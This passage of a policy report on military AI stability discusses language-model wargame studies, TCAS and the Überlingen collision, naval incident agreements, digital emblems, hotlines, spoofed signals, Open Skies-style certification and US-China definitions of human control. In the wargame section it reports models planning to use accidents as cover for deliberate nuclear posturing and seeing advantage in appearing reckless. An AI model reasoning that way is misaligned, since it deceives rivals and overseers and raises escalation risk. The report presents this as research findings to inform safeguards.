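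This is awkward for a shared AI that advises governments, because two rivals could describe the same crisis to the same model and receive different recommendations. Engineers could reduce the random variation, since Jensen and colleagues used a setting that deliberately leaves some randomness in the answers. The governments could also agree to read one joint answer, but they would first have to decide whose interests the model should serve when those interests conflict.

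### People compared with models

Language models seem to be more aggressive than people in similar games, though few studies compare them directly. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be. Both note that the models' choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

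A similar difference appeared in wargames before language models were used. Emery (2021), cited by Rivera and colleagues, found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use than less automated ones. Emery suggested that the computer models left out harms of war that are hard to quantify, and that human players felt how serious their decisions were. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs Hoover's games, told Keating that popular chatbots also readily turned to nuclear weapons in those games. But Keating adds that other researchers have obtained less escalatory advice by changing the instructions.

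People are not always cautious in wargames either. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and shocked its participants. League and Dawson warn that games push players towards action. Human players also know that nobody will die, so experts' choices in a wargame are an imperfect guide to how leaders would behave in a real crisis.

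Explanations are also hard to compare. A War on the Rocks essay argues that much of a wargame's value comes from seeing how and why people decide, because they bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview. Language models can explain their choices at length, but the reasons they give may not be what produced those choices. Payne made the models assess the situation before they acted, but in the open-ended games GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its worsening position and did little about it.

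### From a game to a defence system

Small samples are least useful for judging rare disasters. Claude never chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's study, but it had only 14 opportunities, counting each game as one and its game against itself as two. If its true rate had been 19 per cent, it would still have had about a one in 20 chance of never choosing it in 14 opportunities. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a thousand, Payne would have needed about 3,000 opportunities with no cases. Even then, the result would apply only to that version of the model in those scenarios, and Payne expected newer versions to replace all three models soon.

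Language models, unlike people, can at least play that many games. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that refusing to use AI for this kind of analysis would leave governments with narrower evidence and smaller samples. Extra runs reduce the effect of chance, but if Payne's scoring system rewards the wrong behaviour, three thousand games would only measure more precisely how models respond to that system.

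A fielded defence system also does a different job from a language model playing a president. The model reads a description of a crisis and chooses a policy, while missile-defence software classifies a radar track and applies rules about when to fire. Neither Payne nor Rivera measured how often such software would mistake a rocket stage for a warhead. The games are more relevant to an AI that advises leaders, because it would also read a description of a crisis and recommend a response. But leaders can question or reject advice, whereas nobody could overrule the models in these games.

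The accidents in Payne's wargames come closest to testing whether shared warning data would help. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme than the model had chosen. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, and to its opponent the action looked deliberate. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games.

Each side could make public statements, but its opponent had no independent record to check them against. Sometimes the models planned to exploit the confusion. Claude wrote that an accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and Gemini and GPT-5.2 also saw an advantage in seeming reckless. If governments reasoned this way, a rival would have good reason to doubt an unsupported explanation over a hotline, and data it could check would be more useful. The opponents in Payne's games never received such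 data, so the games cannot show whether it would have made them more restrained.

Researchers could test this by running three versions of the game. In the first, only the side that had the accident would know about it. In the second, that side could send a message that its opponent could not verify. In the third, both sides would receive the same reliable record. Human players could take part too. CSIS, a Washington research institute, ran randomised crisis games in 2023 for *Algorithmic Stability*, using players with at least ten years' experience in national security and varying what the players knew about a rival's use of AI.

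In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. If they did so after the same share of accidents in the first version and after 50 per cent in the third, researchers would need about 60 accidents in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They should also add a version in which one side can falsify the record, because a real attacker might try to pass off the first strike as an accident.

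## Signals and rules for encounters between separate systems

In Payne's wargame, a side that had an accident could explain it but could not prove the explanation. Airliners solve an easier version of this problem. Two aircraft with different owners and crews can exchange data in flight, choose compatible manoeuvres and pass safely, although nobody is in charge of both. Mutual recognition would work similarly, with each state's machines identifying themselves during an encounter and following rules that both states had agreed on beforehand.

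### How two airliners choose opposite manoeuvres

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when air traffic controllers fail to keep aircraft apart. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, it works independently of the controllers' equipment and of the aircraft's own navigation. Each airliner carries its own unit. All the unit needs from another aircraft is a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when it receives an interrogation signal. An encounter between two aircraft with TCAS goes through five steps:

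1. Each unit interrogates the transponders around it, out to about 14 nautical miles, and updates its calculations every second.
2. From several replies in a row, it works out how far away the other aircraft is, how fast the gap is closing and whether the altitudes will match.
3. If the aircraft are getting too close, the crew first receives a traffic advisory, which warns them to look for the other plane. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory follows, with an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".
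4. The units coordinate before they show this instruction. The first one to choose a climb sends a message that rules out a climb for the other. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address switches.
5. The pilots fly the manoeuvre while the units keep recalculating, and the advice can become stronger, weaker or the reverse of what it was.

The main quantity in the third step is a time:

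τ = r ÷ v

Here *r* is the distance between the aircraft and *v* is the speed at which they approach each other. Two airliners flying head-on, each at 450 knots, get a quarter of a nautical mile closer every second. When they are 12 nautical miles apart, *τ* is 48 seconds, which is about when the traffic advisory comes at cruising altitude. The resolution advisory comes at about 35 seconds, when they are less than nine nautical miles apart.

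The tie-break in the fourth step is useful because it is arbitrary. Every transponder has a different address, so the addresses always settle the tie, and nobody has to judge which aircraft deserves to keep its course.

The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS cuts critical near-collisions by more than 90%, although it also causes a few new ones. It offers no protection against an aircraft whose transponder is off. Earlier designs failed partly because they protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment, and partly because they would have raised so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped believing them. TCAS avoided the first problem by using transponders that airliners already carried. Even so, Congress made it compulsory only after an airliner and a private plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

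Competing manufacturers make the TCAS units, but all the units follow the same collision-avoidance logic, which the American research organisation MITRE developed. They are therefore less separate than they look. The logic has contained a flaw, and any flaw in it is a common-mode failure because it exists on every aircraft at once.

### The Überlingen collision

Late on the evening of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard, most of them children, and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Their controller, working alone at two workstations in Zurich, noticed the danger late and ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

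The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly. One of the Russian pilots pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, but the controller repeated the order to descend, and the captain obeyed. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given.

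Germany's accident investigators found that the international rules and the manuals contradicted each other on whether a crew should obey TCAS or the controller. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, required pilots to follow the TCAS instruction even if a controller orders the opposite. Under American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that ignores the instruction effectively takes on responsibility for avoiding the other aircraft.

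The software also relied too heavily on pilots following its instructions. TCAS could already reverse its advice during an encounter, but its conditions for doing so did not cover two aircraft descending together. In 2004, engineers proposed a change for cases in which one aircraft does not follow its instruction (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). With this change, TCAS could have told the Boeing's crew to climb once the Tupolev was clearly descending. The same update replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had misunderstood the old wording and steered the wrong way.

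The new standard was approved in June 2008. FAA slides give December 2015 as the deadline for updating all aircraft in Europe that must carry TCAS. Correcting a known flaw across one region took more than 13 years, even though nobody in the industry wanted the flaw to stay.

Two rival militaries would need to settle the question that the Tupolev's captain faced, whether to follow the machine or the human controller. An automated ship might agree with an approaching foreign ship that each will turn right, while an officer ashore who cannot see this exchange orders it to turn left. Aviation solved the problem by ranking the machine's instruction above the controller's. That rule fits badly with governments' promises of human control over weapons. Governments could reconcile the two by giving the agreed manoeuvre priority for steering only, and leaving every decision about firing to a person.

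### Rules for rival navies

Both crews at Überlingen wanted to avoid a collision, but naval commanders sometimes risk one to make a point. On two successive days in May 1967, Soviet destroyers scraped against the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required warships to follow the international rules for preventing collisions, to keep a safe distance when they shadowed each other, and to announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals. It banned crews from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, and pilots from simulating attacks on them. Each navy warned of exercises that might endanger shipping. Officers from both sides met every year to review incidents.

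The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail, and it did not cover the secret tracking of submerged submarines. Its narrow scope probably helped it last, because neither navy had to give up anything it considered essential, but it also left some disputes unaddressed. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in a part of the Black Sea that Moscow claimed as its own waters. The crews knew the rules for avoiding a collision, but their governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there.

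Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre note in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement is seen as having reduced accidental escalation. They add that the United States and China signed comparable agreements in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft continued. Written rules evidently work only when both governments care more about preventing incidents than about putting pressure on each other.

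### An agreement for autonomous machines

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would extend such rules to machines, mainly at sea and in the air. A captain ordered to defend a territorial claim without starting a war can use common sense, but an autonomous ship follows its program even in situations its programmers never imagined. If the ship is out of radio contact, nobody can call it back.

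Prize law, which governed the capture of ships in wartime, offers a historical precedent for drones that operate out of contact. Naval ships and privateers (private ships with a licence to raid) also spent long periods beyond the reach of their governments, so European states agreed on which vessels these ships could attack, how ships should identify themselves and how to treat the crews.

A state cannot see the program inside a rival's drone. Horowitz and Scharre therefore want rules about outward behaviour, which other ships and aircraft can observe. For example, a state can easily use radar to check whether a drone obeys a rule to stay 500 metres away from foreign ships, but it cannot easily check whether the drone obeys a rule against containing aggressive software.

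Right of way is the simplest subject for such a rule, because the international collision rules already cover it. When two powered ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard. When their courses cross, the ship with the other on its starboard side gives way. Like the TCAS tie-break, these rules give one answer regardless of who is more important, and an engineer can program them.

Horowitz and Scharre also consider using paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous a machine is. Fighter pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles beneath it. That signal is convincing because the missiles are there, but a state could paint the wrong colour on a drone. A marking's meaning is also hard to define, since one machine may have several modes. Even operators have misunderstood what their own automated systems would do, sometimes with fatal results,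 and foreign officers would know less. A signal that everyone trusts but some misread could be more dangerous than no signal, as the TCAS instruction to "adjust" showed on a small scale. Marking a ship as uncrewed might even encourage an attack, because sinking it would kill no one.

A state could instead declare how its machines will respond. It might announce that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will always return fire. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that this rule could be stable if every navy adopted it, because no captain would gain by shooting at such a ship.

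This stability depends on the machines correctly detecting when they are under fire. Suppose two navies' autonomous ships meet 20 times a day, and each ship wrongly detects fire from the other once in 10,000 encounters. With 7,300 encounters a year and two ships in each, a ship would fire by mistake about three times every two years. The other ship, now really under attack, would fire back as its government had promised. A declared response therefore needs a limit, such as a single warning shot before an officer takes over.

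The agreement could also close some areas to autonomous machines. Horowitz and Scharre suggest areas such as demilitarised zones, airliners' flight paths and waters claimed by both states. An accident would do the most harm in disputed waters, but agreement is also hardest there because a government that withdraws its drones may appear to be weakening its claim. Horowitz and Scharre expect the measure to work best where both sides already acknowledge the dispute and have some rules for keeping their forces apart.

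Finally, governments could tell each other before sending autonomous machines into a disputed area, and military officers could meet to ask questions about how the machines behave. At least one prominent Chinese officer, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, has been sympathetic to the idea. In February 2020 he argued for American-Chinese confidence-building measures that would include military AI, modelled on the 1972 agreement.

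### Marks for computers

Drones can carry painted markings, but an AI system that breaks into a computer network may have no way to tell a hospital's server from an army's. Since 2020, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has worked on a digital emblem, an electronic equivalent of the red cross on an ambulance. The emblem would identify systems protected by international humanitarian law to attackers, but it would not block an attack.

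In a design from researchers at ETH Zurich, a hospital attaches a short digital certificate to its servers and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. A government or the ICRC signs a second certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine hospital. Anyone can check both signatures, but forging them requires the keys. Checking for the emblem resembles ordinary internet traffic, so attackers who want to respect it can look for it without revealing their operation.

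The emblem is still being developed. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes the states that have joined the Geneva Conventions, encouraged the ICRC to continue its work. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, has since set up a working group on digital emblems. States would still have to give the emblem legal force, for example by amending the 1977 protocol annex that specifies the existing emblems. There is a legal precedent for an electronic signal, because that annex already allows medical aircraft to identify themselves by transponder.

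Rivals might want a similar mark for the networks that control nuclear weapons, so that an autonomous hacking program would recognise them and leave them alone. But the mark would also show an enemy where those networks are. Hospitals face this risk too, since criminals could use the emblem to find victims, though a hospital's address is rarely a secret. A state might also put the mark on ordinary military computers to shield them. An outside body can confirm that a building is a hospital, but no government would let one inspect its nuclear command system to check that the mark is used properly.

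### Red lines and a hotline

In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), American expert Sisson and Chinese expert Jiang proposed rules to protect these networks. Both belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Its work helps inform official talks.

AsiaOne reports that Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command networks or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines, meaning acts that both governments would rule out. These would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the same words for different practices.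 Xiao Qian, a Chinese respondent to Sisson in the same dialogue, had earlier argued for red lines that both countries recognise.

Unlike Horowitz and Scharre's rules, these depend on something the attacked country cannot observe. A country that finds an intruder's software in its nuclear command network cannot tell whether a person authorised the attack. A ban on entering those networks would therefore be easier to check than a rule about who gave the order, though intelligence agencies would resist it because they presumably want to know what the networks contain.

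A red line can also make an accident look worse. Suppose both governments have promised that no AI will attack nuclear command systems unless a person orders it, and American software then enters a Chinese command system because of a fault. If Beijing believes the promise, it will conclude that someone in Washington gave the order. The red lines therefore depend on Jiang's other proposal, a military hotline on which Washington could say at once that the intrusion was an accident.

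Hotlines between rivals go back to June 1963, when Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. It began as a teleprinter link because written messages are harder to misunderstand than a hurried conversation through interpreters. A hotline only helps if messages get through. About two minutes before the Überlingen collision, German controllers in Karlsruhe saw on their own radar that the two aircraft were in danger. They telephoned Zurich repeatedly but could not get through, because the main telephone system was down for maintenance and the backup was faulty.

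Officers' lack of authority is a bigger obstacle to hotline communication with China than equipment. Freeman blames Beijing's slow answers on a rigid hierarchy that leaves junior officers little freedom to act. A new hotline would have the same problem unless both governments authorised duty officers in advance to pass on a few specified facts, such as when a fault occurred and which systems it affected, without waiting for a political decision.

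The two governments have published few details of the AI-incident channel they agreed on that September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

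### False signals

An attacker can send false signals. A drone on its way to bomb a port could broadcast that it is on a routine patrol, and a third country that wanted to start a war could imitate either side.

Cryptography prevents forged signals fairly well. If each state signs its messages with a secret key, as in the digital emblem, an outsider cannot produce a valid message. Including the time and position in the message stops anyone from recording a genuine signal and replaying it later or elsewhere. But a signature only proves who sent a message, so a state can still sign a false one.

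How much such lies matter depends on how common they are. As an invented example, suppose one in 100 drones approaching state B's coast is part of an attack, and equipment faults stop 5 per cent of the harmless ones from sending the agreed signal.

| How often attackers fake the signal | Chance of an attack if B receives the signal | Chance of an attack if B receives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 17% |
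| Half the time | 0.5% | 9% |
| Always | 1% | 0 |

If attackers always fake the signal, receiving it leaves B's estimate of the chance of an attack at about 1 per cent. If attackers can never fake it, receiving it rules out an attack, but silence becomes alarming. B would then suspect every drone with a broken transmitter, although five out of six silent drones would still be harmless. The more reliable the signal, the more important it is that B responds to silence with a question or a closer look instead of firing straight away.

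Horowitz and Scharre conclude that signals need strong incentives for honesty. One way to create them is to include facts the other side can check. In the hypothetical case of the falling rocket stage, A's battery would report that it was launching two interceptors and no more, and B's satellites would soon show whether that was true. States also have a reason to be honest if they want their later signals to be believed. The laws of war forbid perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to attack, and armies have a selfish reason to obey, because an enemy who has seen one false surrender may stop accepting real ones. Similarly, a state that faked a patrol signal would lose the use of it afterwards. That loss would outweigh the gain from winning a skirmish, but not the gain from a successful surprise attack at the start of a major war. B can therefore rely on these signals when one or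 two drones approach, but much less when hundreds do.

### Losing surprise

Announcing a machine's identity and plans may give away its position, which is one reason military aircraft often fly with their transponders off. A state that publishes how its machines respond also helps a rival learn how far it can go without triggering a response.

States can limit what their signals reveal by announcing only what the other side can already see. State B's satellites detect the hot exhaust of state A's interceptors anyway, so a message explaining the launch reveals little. A surface drone could transmit only when a foreign ship came within sight. An underwater drone that depends on staying hidden would remain outside the agreement, as submerged submarines did in 1972. Declarations can also be general, since "It will not fire first" reveals much less than the exact conditions under which a machine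 would open fire.

Going silent still has a disadvantage for an attacker. If A's drones transmit every day and suddenly stop, B will suspect that something is about to happen. To avoid giving this warning, an attacker would have to keep sending false signals, with the consequences described above. A government that has no plan to attack benefits from this, because it would get the same warning if the other side's drones went silent.

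### When fighting starts

Rules for encounters may fail when states need them most. Prize law required a warship to stop a merchant ship and provide for the safety of its crew before sinking it. In the First World War, a submarine had to surface to do this, and on the surface even a lightly armed merchant ship might sink it. States did not adapt the rule to submarines, and the advantage of breaking it was too great, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

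Supporters can reply that these agreements are meant to work before a war, by keeping an incident from becoming one. Some also survive limited fighting. Horowitz and Scharre point out that Indian and Chinese soldiers generally avoided using firearms in their deadly border clashes of 2020, consistent with earlier agreements between the two countries, and that this probably reduced deaths. Neither army had much to gain by shooting first when the other could shoot back, whereas submarine captains in 1917 had a great deal to gain. Governments that draft rules for autonomous machines can ask in advance whether a machine that obeyed a rule would be an easy target. A machine required to approach a foreign ship slowly with its lights on might be, while one required to turn right when meeting a ship head-on probably would not.

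### Too fast for a hotline

A hotline would be too slow to help in the rapid machine-to-machine escalation that the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns about. If each side's software responds to the other's in a tenth of a second, each side will respond 1,500 times during a five-minute telephone call.

TCAS offers a possible model for avoiding this problem. Its units exchange messages directly, and at Überlingen they coordinated compatible instructions without the controller's help. Two military systems could do something similar. When A's defensive software detected a fault in itself, it could immediately send B's software a signed message, and B's software could delay its response until an officer had reviewed the case.

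An attacker could send the message along with a real attack to freeze B's defences. B should therefore let the message delay only retaliation. In a network incident, for example, B's software could keep blocking A's traffic and disconnecting infected machines, but would wait before striking A's computers. B could still shoot down a missile. A false message would then delay B's counterattack by a few minutes, which matters much less than leaving B undefended for that long.

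A hotline cannot stop a network exchange that is over in seconds, but it remains useful because leaders still decide whether to answer with aircraft or missiles, and they have minutes or hours in which an explanation could change their minds. Whether the report comes by call or automatic message, A's software has to notice its own fault first. In June 1980, for example, NORAD's staff could not see what their faulty chip was sending out. B's willingness to wait would depend on how well A had tested its system and how much of that testing A had let B see.

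## Certifying each other's systems

In a crisis, state B is more likely to wait for an explanation from state A if it already knows how A's system behaves. Under certification, A tests its system against a standard that both states accept, and B relies on the result. Countries routinely do this with radios and airliners, and the United States and Russia did it for nearly two decades with military observation aircraft.

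### Accepting another country's tests

A company that wants to sell a radio in two countries may have to pay for tests in both. Under a 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Union, each side's laboratories can test telecommunications equipment against the other's rules, and the other's authorities accept the results. Each side keeps its own rules and recognises only the other's ability to test. Recognition goes further inside the EU, where a country must generally admit goods that are legally on sale in another member state, even if the two countries' rules differ. Rivals would probably accept only the narrower arrangement, because each state would still have a say in the standard when its rival ran the tests.

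Somebody also has to check the testers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from forestry, where more than forty organisations certify companies against one standard and a single accreditation body oversees them all. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls for governments to extend the international accreditation networks to AI, partly because companies could then enter foreign markets without repeating tests.

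Aviation has a similar system. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must accept a visiting airliner's airworthiness certificate if the country that issued it applied at least the international minimum standards. China's aviation law contains the same rule. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the standards and audits governments' oversight of their airlines. ICAO cannot ground airlines, but Trager and colleagues explain that the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short.

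The Boeing 737 MAX shows what happens when a regulator loses other countries' trust. Its new software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing made it more powerful after an early safety assessment. The FAA left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and other regulators largely relied on the FAA. False sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

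China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the EU did so a day later. The FAA held out for one more day. The FAA cleared a corrected version in November 2020, but European regulators carried out their own review and did not clear it until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not fly the aircraft commercially again until 2023.

These governments could withdraw recognition effectively because they controlled their own airspace, and grounding the 737 MAX protected passengers. B cannot shut down A's missile defence. If B stopped trusting A's certificate, it could only change its own behaviour, for example by waiting less time for an explanation before retaliating. Losing recognition would therefore make both states less safe.

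### How Open Skies inspections worked

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. Moscow refused, but 24 countries signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. Bell and Wier (2019), in *Open Skies Treaty*, count 34 members and 1,426 flights by the beginning of 2019. Members shared the photographs, so a small country could see the same evidence of troop movements as the United States could.

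Each government had to be sure that a rival's aircraft was not carrying better spying equipment than the treaty allowed. The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) limits cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, infrared sensors to 50 centimetres and radar to three metres. This was enough to tell a tank from a truck. Members could use only sensors that every other member could buy. The sensors also needed covers that crews could remove only from outside the aircraft, so nobody could take pictures on the way to the agreed starting point.

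The treaty's certification annex, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes, sets out how the owner of an aircraft had to prove that it met these limits:

1. At least 14 days beforehand, the owner sent the other countries photographs of each sensor and instructions for operating it.
2. Foreign inspectors examined the parked aircraft for up to three eight-hour periods. The owner had to open compartments and remove panels for them. They could take measurements and keep their notes without showing them to the owner.
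3. The aircraft flew over a calibration target, which for cameras was a set of black and white bars of different widths. Inspectors could check the target beforehand and watch the operators during the flight.
4. Both sides studied the pictures together. The narrowest bar that they could still make out gave the camera's resolution.
5. The participants wrote a joint report. If they could not agree on it, the aircraft could not make observation flights.

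A camera captures less detail from higher up, so the report also set a minimum height. For example, a camera that could distinguish 20-centimetre bars from 2,000 metres could distinguish bars of about 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres, and the aircraft would have to stay above 3,000 metres.

Owners had to present only one aircraft of each type. To replace a sensor, they had to give 90 days' notice and have the new one certified. A country that later suspected a sensor of exceeding the limits could ask for a demonstration flight. The country under observation could also insist that the visitors use its aircraft instead of their own.

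### Disputes and withdrawal

Russia announced in February 2016 that it would put a new digital camera on one of its aircraft. Air Force Times' *US, Russia remain at impasse over nuclear treaty flights* (2018) reports that Pentagon officials and members of Congress feared the camera would collect better information than the American equipment. Its resolution was within the limit, but the head of the American Defense Intelligence Agency suggested Russia might use software to extract more from digital images. Bell and Wier reply that Russia could process commercial satellite pictures in the same way. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017), those pictures had a resolution of 25 centimetres, already sharper than the treaty allowed.

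Russia later fitted the camera to a new aircraft, the Tu-214. Inspectors joined four demonstration flights in May 2018 (Shephard Media, *Russia begins Tu-214ON certification*, 2018), and more than 70 experts from 23 countries took part in the final stage that September (Russian Aviation, *US certifies Russian Tu-214 aircraft for Open Skies Treaty flights*, 2018). Only the United States refused to sign the report. It gave no reason, although members had approved the same camera for two other Russian aircraft in 2016. Washington reversed its decision eight days later (Reif, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, 2018), and a State Department official said that the aircraft and sensor met every requirement (Military Times, *US reverses course, certifies Russian Open Skies aircraft*, 2018). The unanimity rule protected every member from a careless inspection, but it also let one government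 block an aircraft that had passed inspection.

The more serious disputes were about where aircraft could fly. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also kept aircraft away from its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and over the missile interceptors at Fort Greely, Alaska. A quarrel between Russia and Georgia then kept members from agreeing on a regular flight schedule for 2018.

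President Trump announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would leave the Open Skies treaty, citing Russian violations (*Treaty on Open Skies*). The withdrawal took effect that November, and Russia left in December 2021. *U.S. Open Skies Aircraft Destined for Scrapyard* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports that the US Air Force decided to scrap its two observation aircraft after spending $41.5 million in one year on new digital sensors. The remaining members could still fly over each other, but most had valued the treaty mainly for flights over Russia, which were no longer possible.

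Open Skies gives some reason to think that rival states can inspect each other's equipment successfully. For years, their experts looked behind the panels of each other's aircraft, measured what the cameras could capture and usually agreed on the results. But agreeing on the equipment did not settle the governments' territorial disputes, and the certificates lost most of their value once the flights over Russia stopped.

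### What an inspector of military AI would need to see

To prepare for an incident like the hypothetical falling rocket stage, A could invite B's inspectors to examine four parts of its missile-defence battery.

| What A could certify | What B's inspectors would need to see | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The software identifying objects, some of them chosen by B | A real object differs from all the test objects |
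| Human approval | Operators handling true and false alarms in a drill | Operators approve everything under pressure |
| Limits on action | Failed attempts to fire too many interceptors or outside an agreed area | A changes the limits later |
| Incident logs | Complete records that A cannot secretly edit | The system never recorded the fault |

The test results would be the hardest part of Open Skies to copy. A camera that can distinguish 30-centimetre bars can also distinguish 40-centimetre ones, so a few measurements describe its performance well. But software that recognises one falling rocket stage may still misidentify another that tumbles differently. Inspectors would need to test the software on thousands of varied examples, which A must not see beforehand because its engineers could otherwise train the software to pass. Each state could prepare half the examples and reveal them on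 the day of the test.

Software is easier to inspect than aircraft in one respect, because copies of a program are identical. B's inspectors could record the tested program's digital fingerprint, then check whether the software in a few randomly chosen batteries matches it. They would not have to read the code, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to show the other.

To check human approval, inspectors would have to examine how operators use the approval button, as well as whether the battery has one. In a reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao observes that the human role in many systems amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight", and argues that states should have to demonstrate real control. Jeong and Yeo, in *Preventing Blind Trust*, cite reports that Israeli operators spent as little as 20 seconds checking each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Inspectors could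 test whether operators exercise real control by mixing false alarms into a drill. If A's operators approved all 50 launches, including ten at harmless objects, their approval would add nothing to the software's assessment.

Limits on action are the easiest part to test because inspectors can try to break them. They might order the battery to fire a third interceptor when the agreed maximum is two, or to aim at an object on B's side of the border. Limits that held would reassure B even if the battery's software sometimes misidentified objects, because they would keep any mistake small.

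Logs matter after an accident. Sun wants states to sort AI failures into categories and report regularly on cases where a system did something unexpected, such as a missile defence system failing to recognise a threat. Colin Kahl, another respondent, suggests that Washington and Beijing agree on a common list of failure types. Without one, their records would be hard to compare.

A would not want B to read its logs every day, but it could keep each day's log secret and send B a digital fingerprint of it. If the battery later fired by mistake, A could hand over that day's log, and B could confirm that it matched the fingerprint. A match would prove that A had not rewritten the log after the accident, though A could still have falsified it before sending the fingerprint.

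### Two definitions of human control

Before inspectors can certify that people control a weapon, their governments have to agree on what control means. American and Chinese experts in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University found early on that they lacked shared definitions, according to Brookings (2025). Each team then wrote a glossary to show the other exactly what it meant by its terms. The teams published the first versions in August 2024. Neither glossary is official, and the two governments have not adopted a common one.

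The American glossary in Brookings (2024) divides "meaningful human control" into three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure the action is lawful; and the designers have tested the weapon and the operators have been properly trained. This is more specific than the Pentagon's flexible standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

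Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) notes that "meaningful human control" is not an official Chinese military term. The Chinese experts take it to mean that a person confirms the machine's work at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes.

These definitions sound alike but could give opposite results. Suppose one of A's officers studies the situation and switches a battery to automatic for an hour, during which it may fire at anything that meets its settings. This could satisfy the American definition, which does not clearly require a separate decision for each target, but it would fail the Chinese one because nobody confirms each strike. If another officer instead approves every target after a two-second glance, that officer has confirmed each strike, as the Chinese definition requires, but has hardly made the informed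 decision that the American one requires.

China's official position also leaves a gap between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper quoted in the Chinese glossary, Beijing calls such weapons "unacceptable" if they are lethal, need no human control throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways people cannot predict. If all five features are required, few real weapons would count as unacceptable. "Acceptable" weapons always allow a person to intervene. A missile that nobody can recall after launch, but that does not kill indiscriminately or learn, seems to fit neither category.

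In February 2025 the experts proposed 20 further terms, on the risks of AI, and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They still differ over "loss of control". The American glossary describes it as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) finds no established Chinese definition and treats the term as the opposite of control, which revives the earlier disagreement.

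Jeong and Yeo want the two governments to settle in official talks what "meaningful" and "appropriate" require. The governments now have an opportunity, because Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). But negotiators could also write a standard without these words. For example, they might require a named officer to see the radar track and approve each interceptor separately. Inspectors could test that rule even if the two governments never agreed whether it amounted to meaningful control.

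### Certifying governments instead of machines

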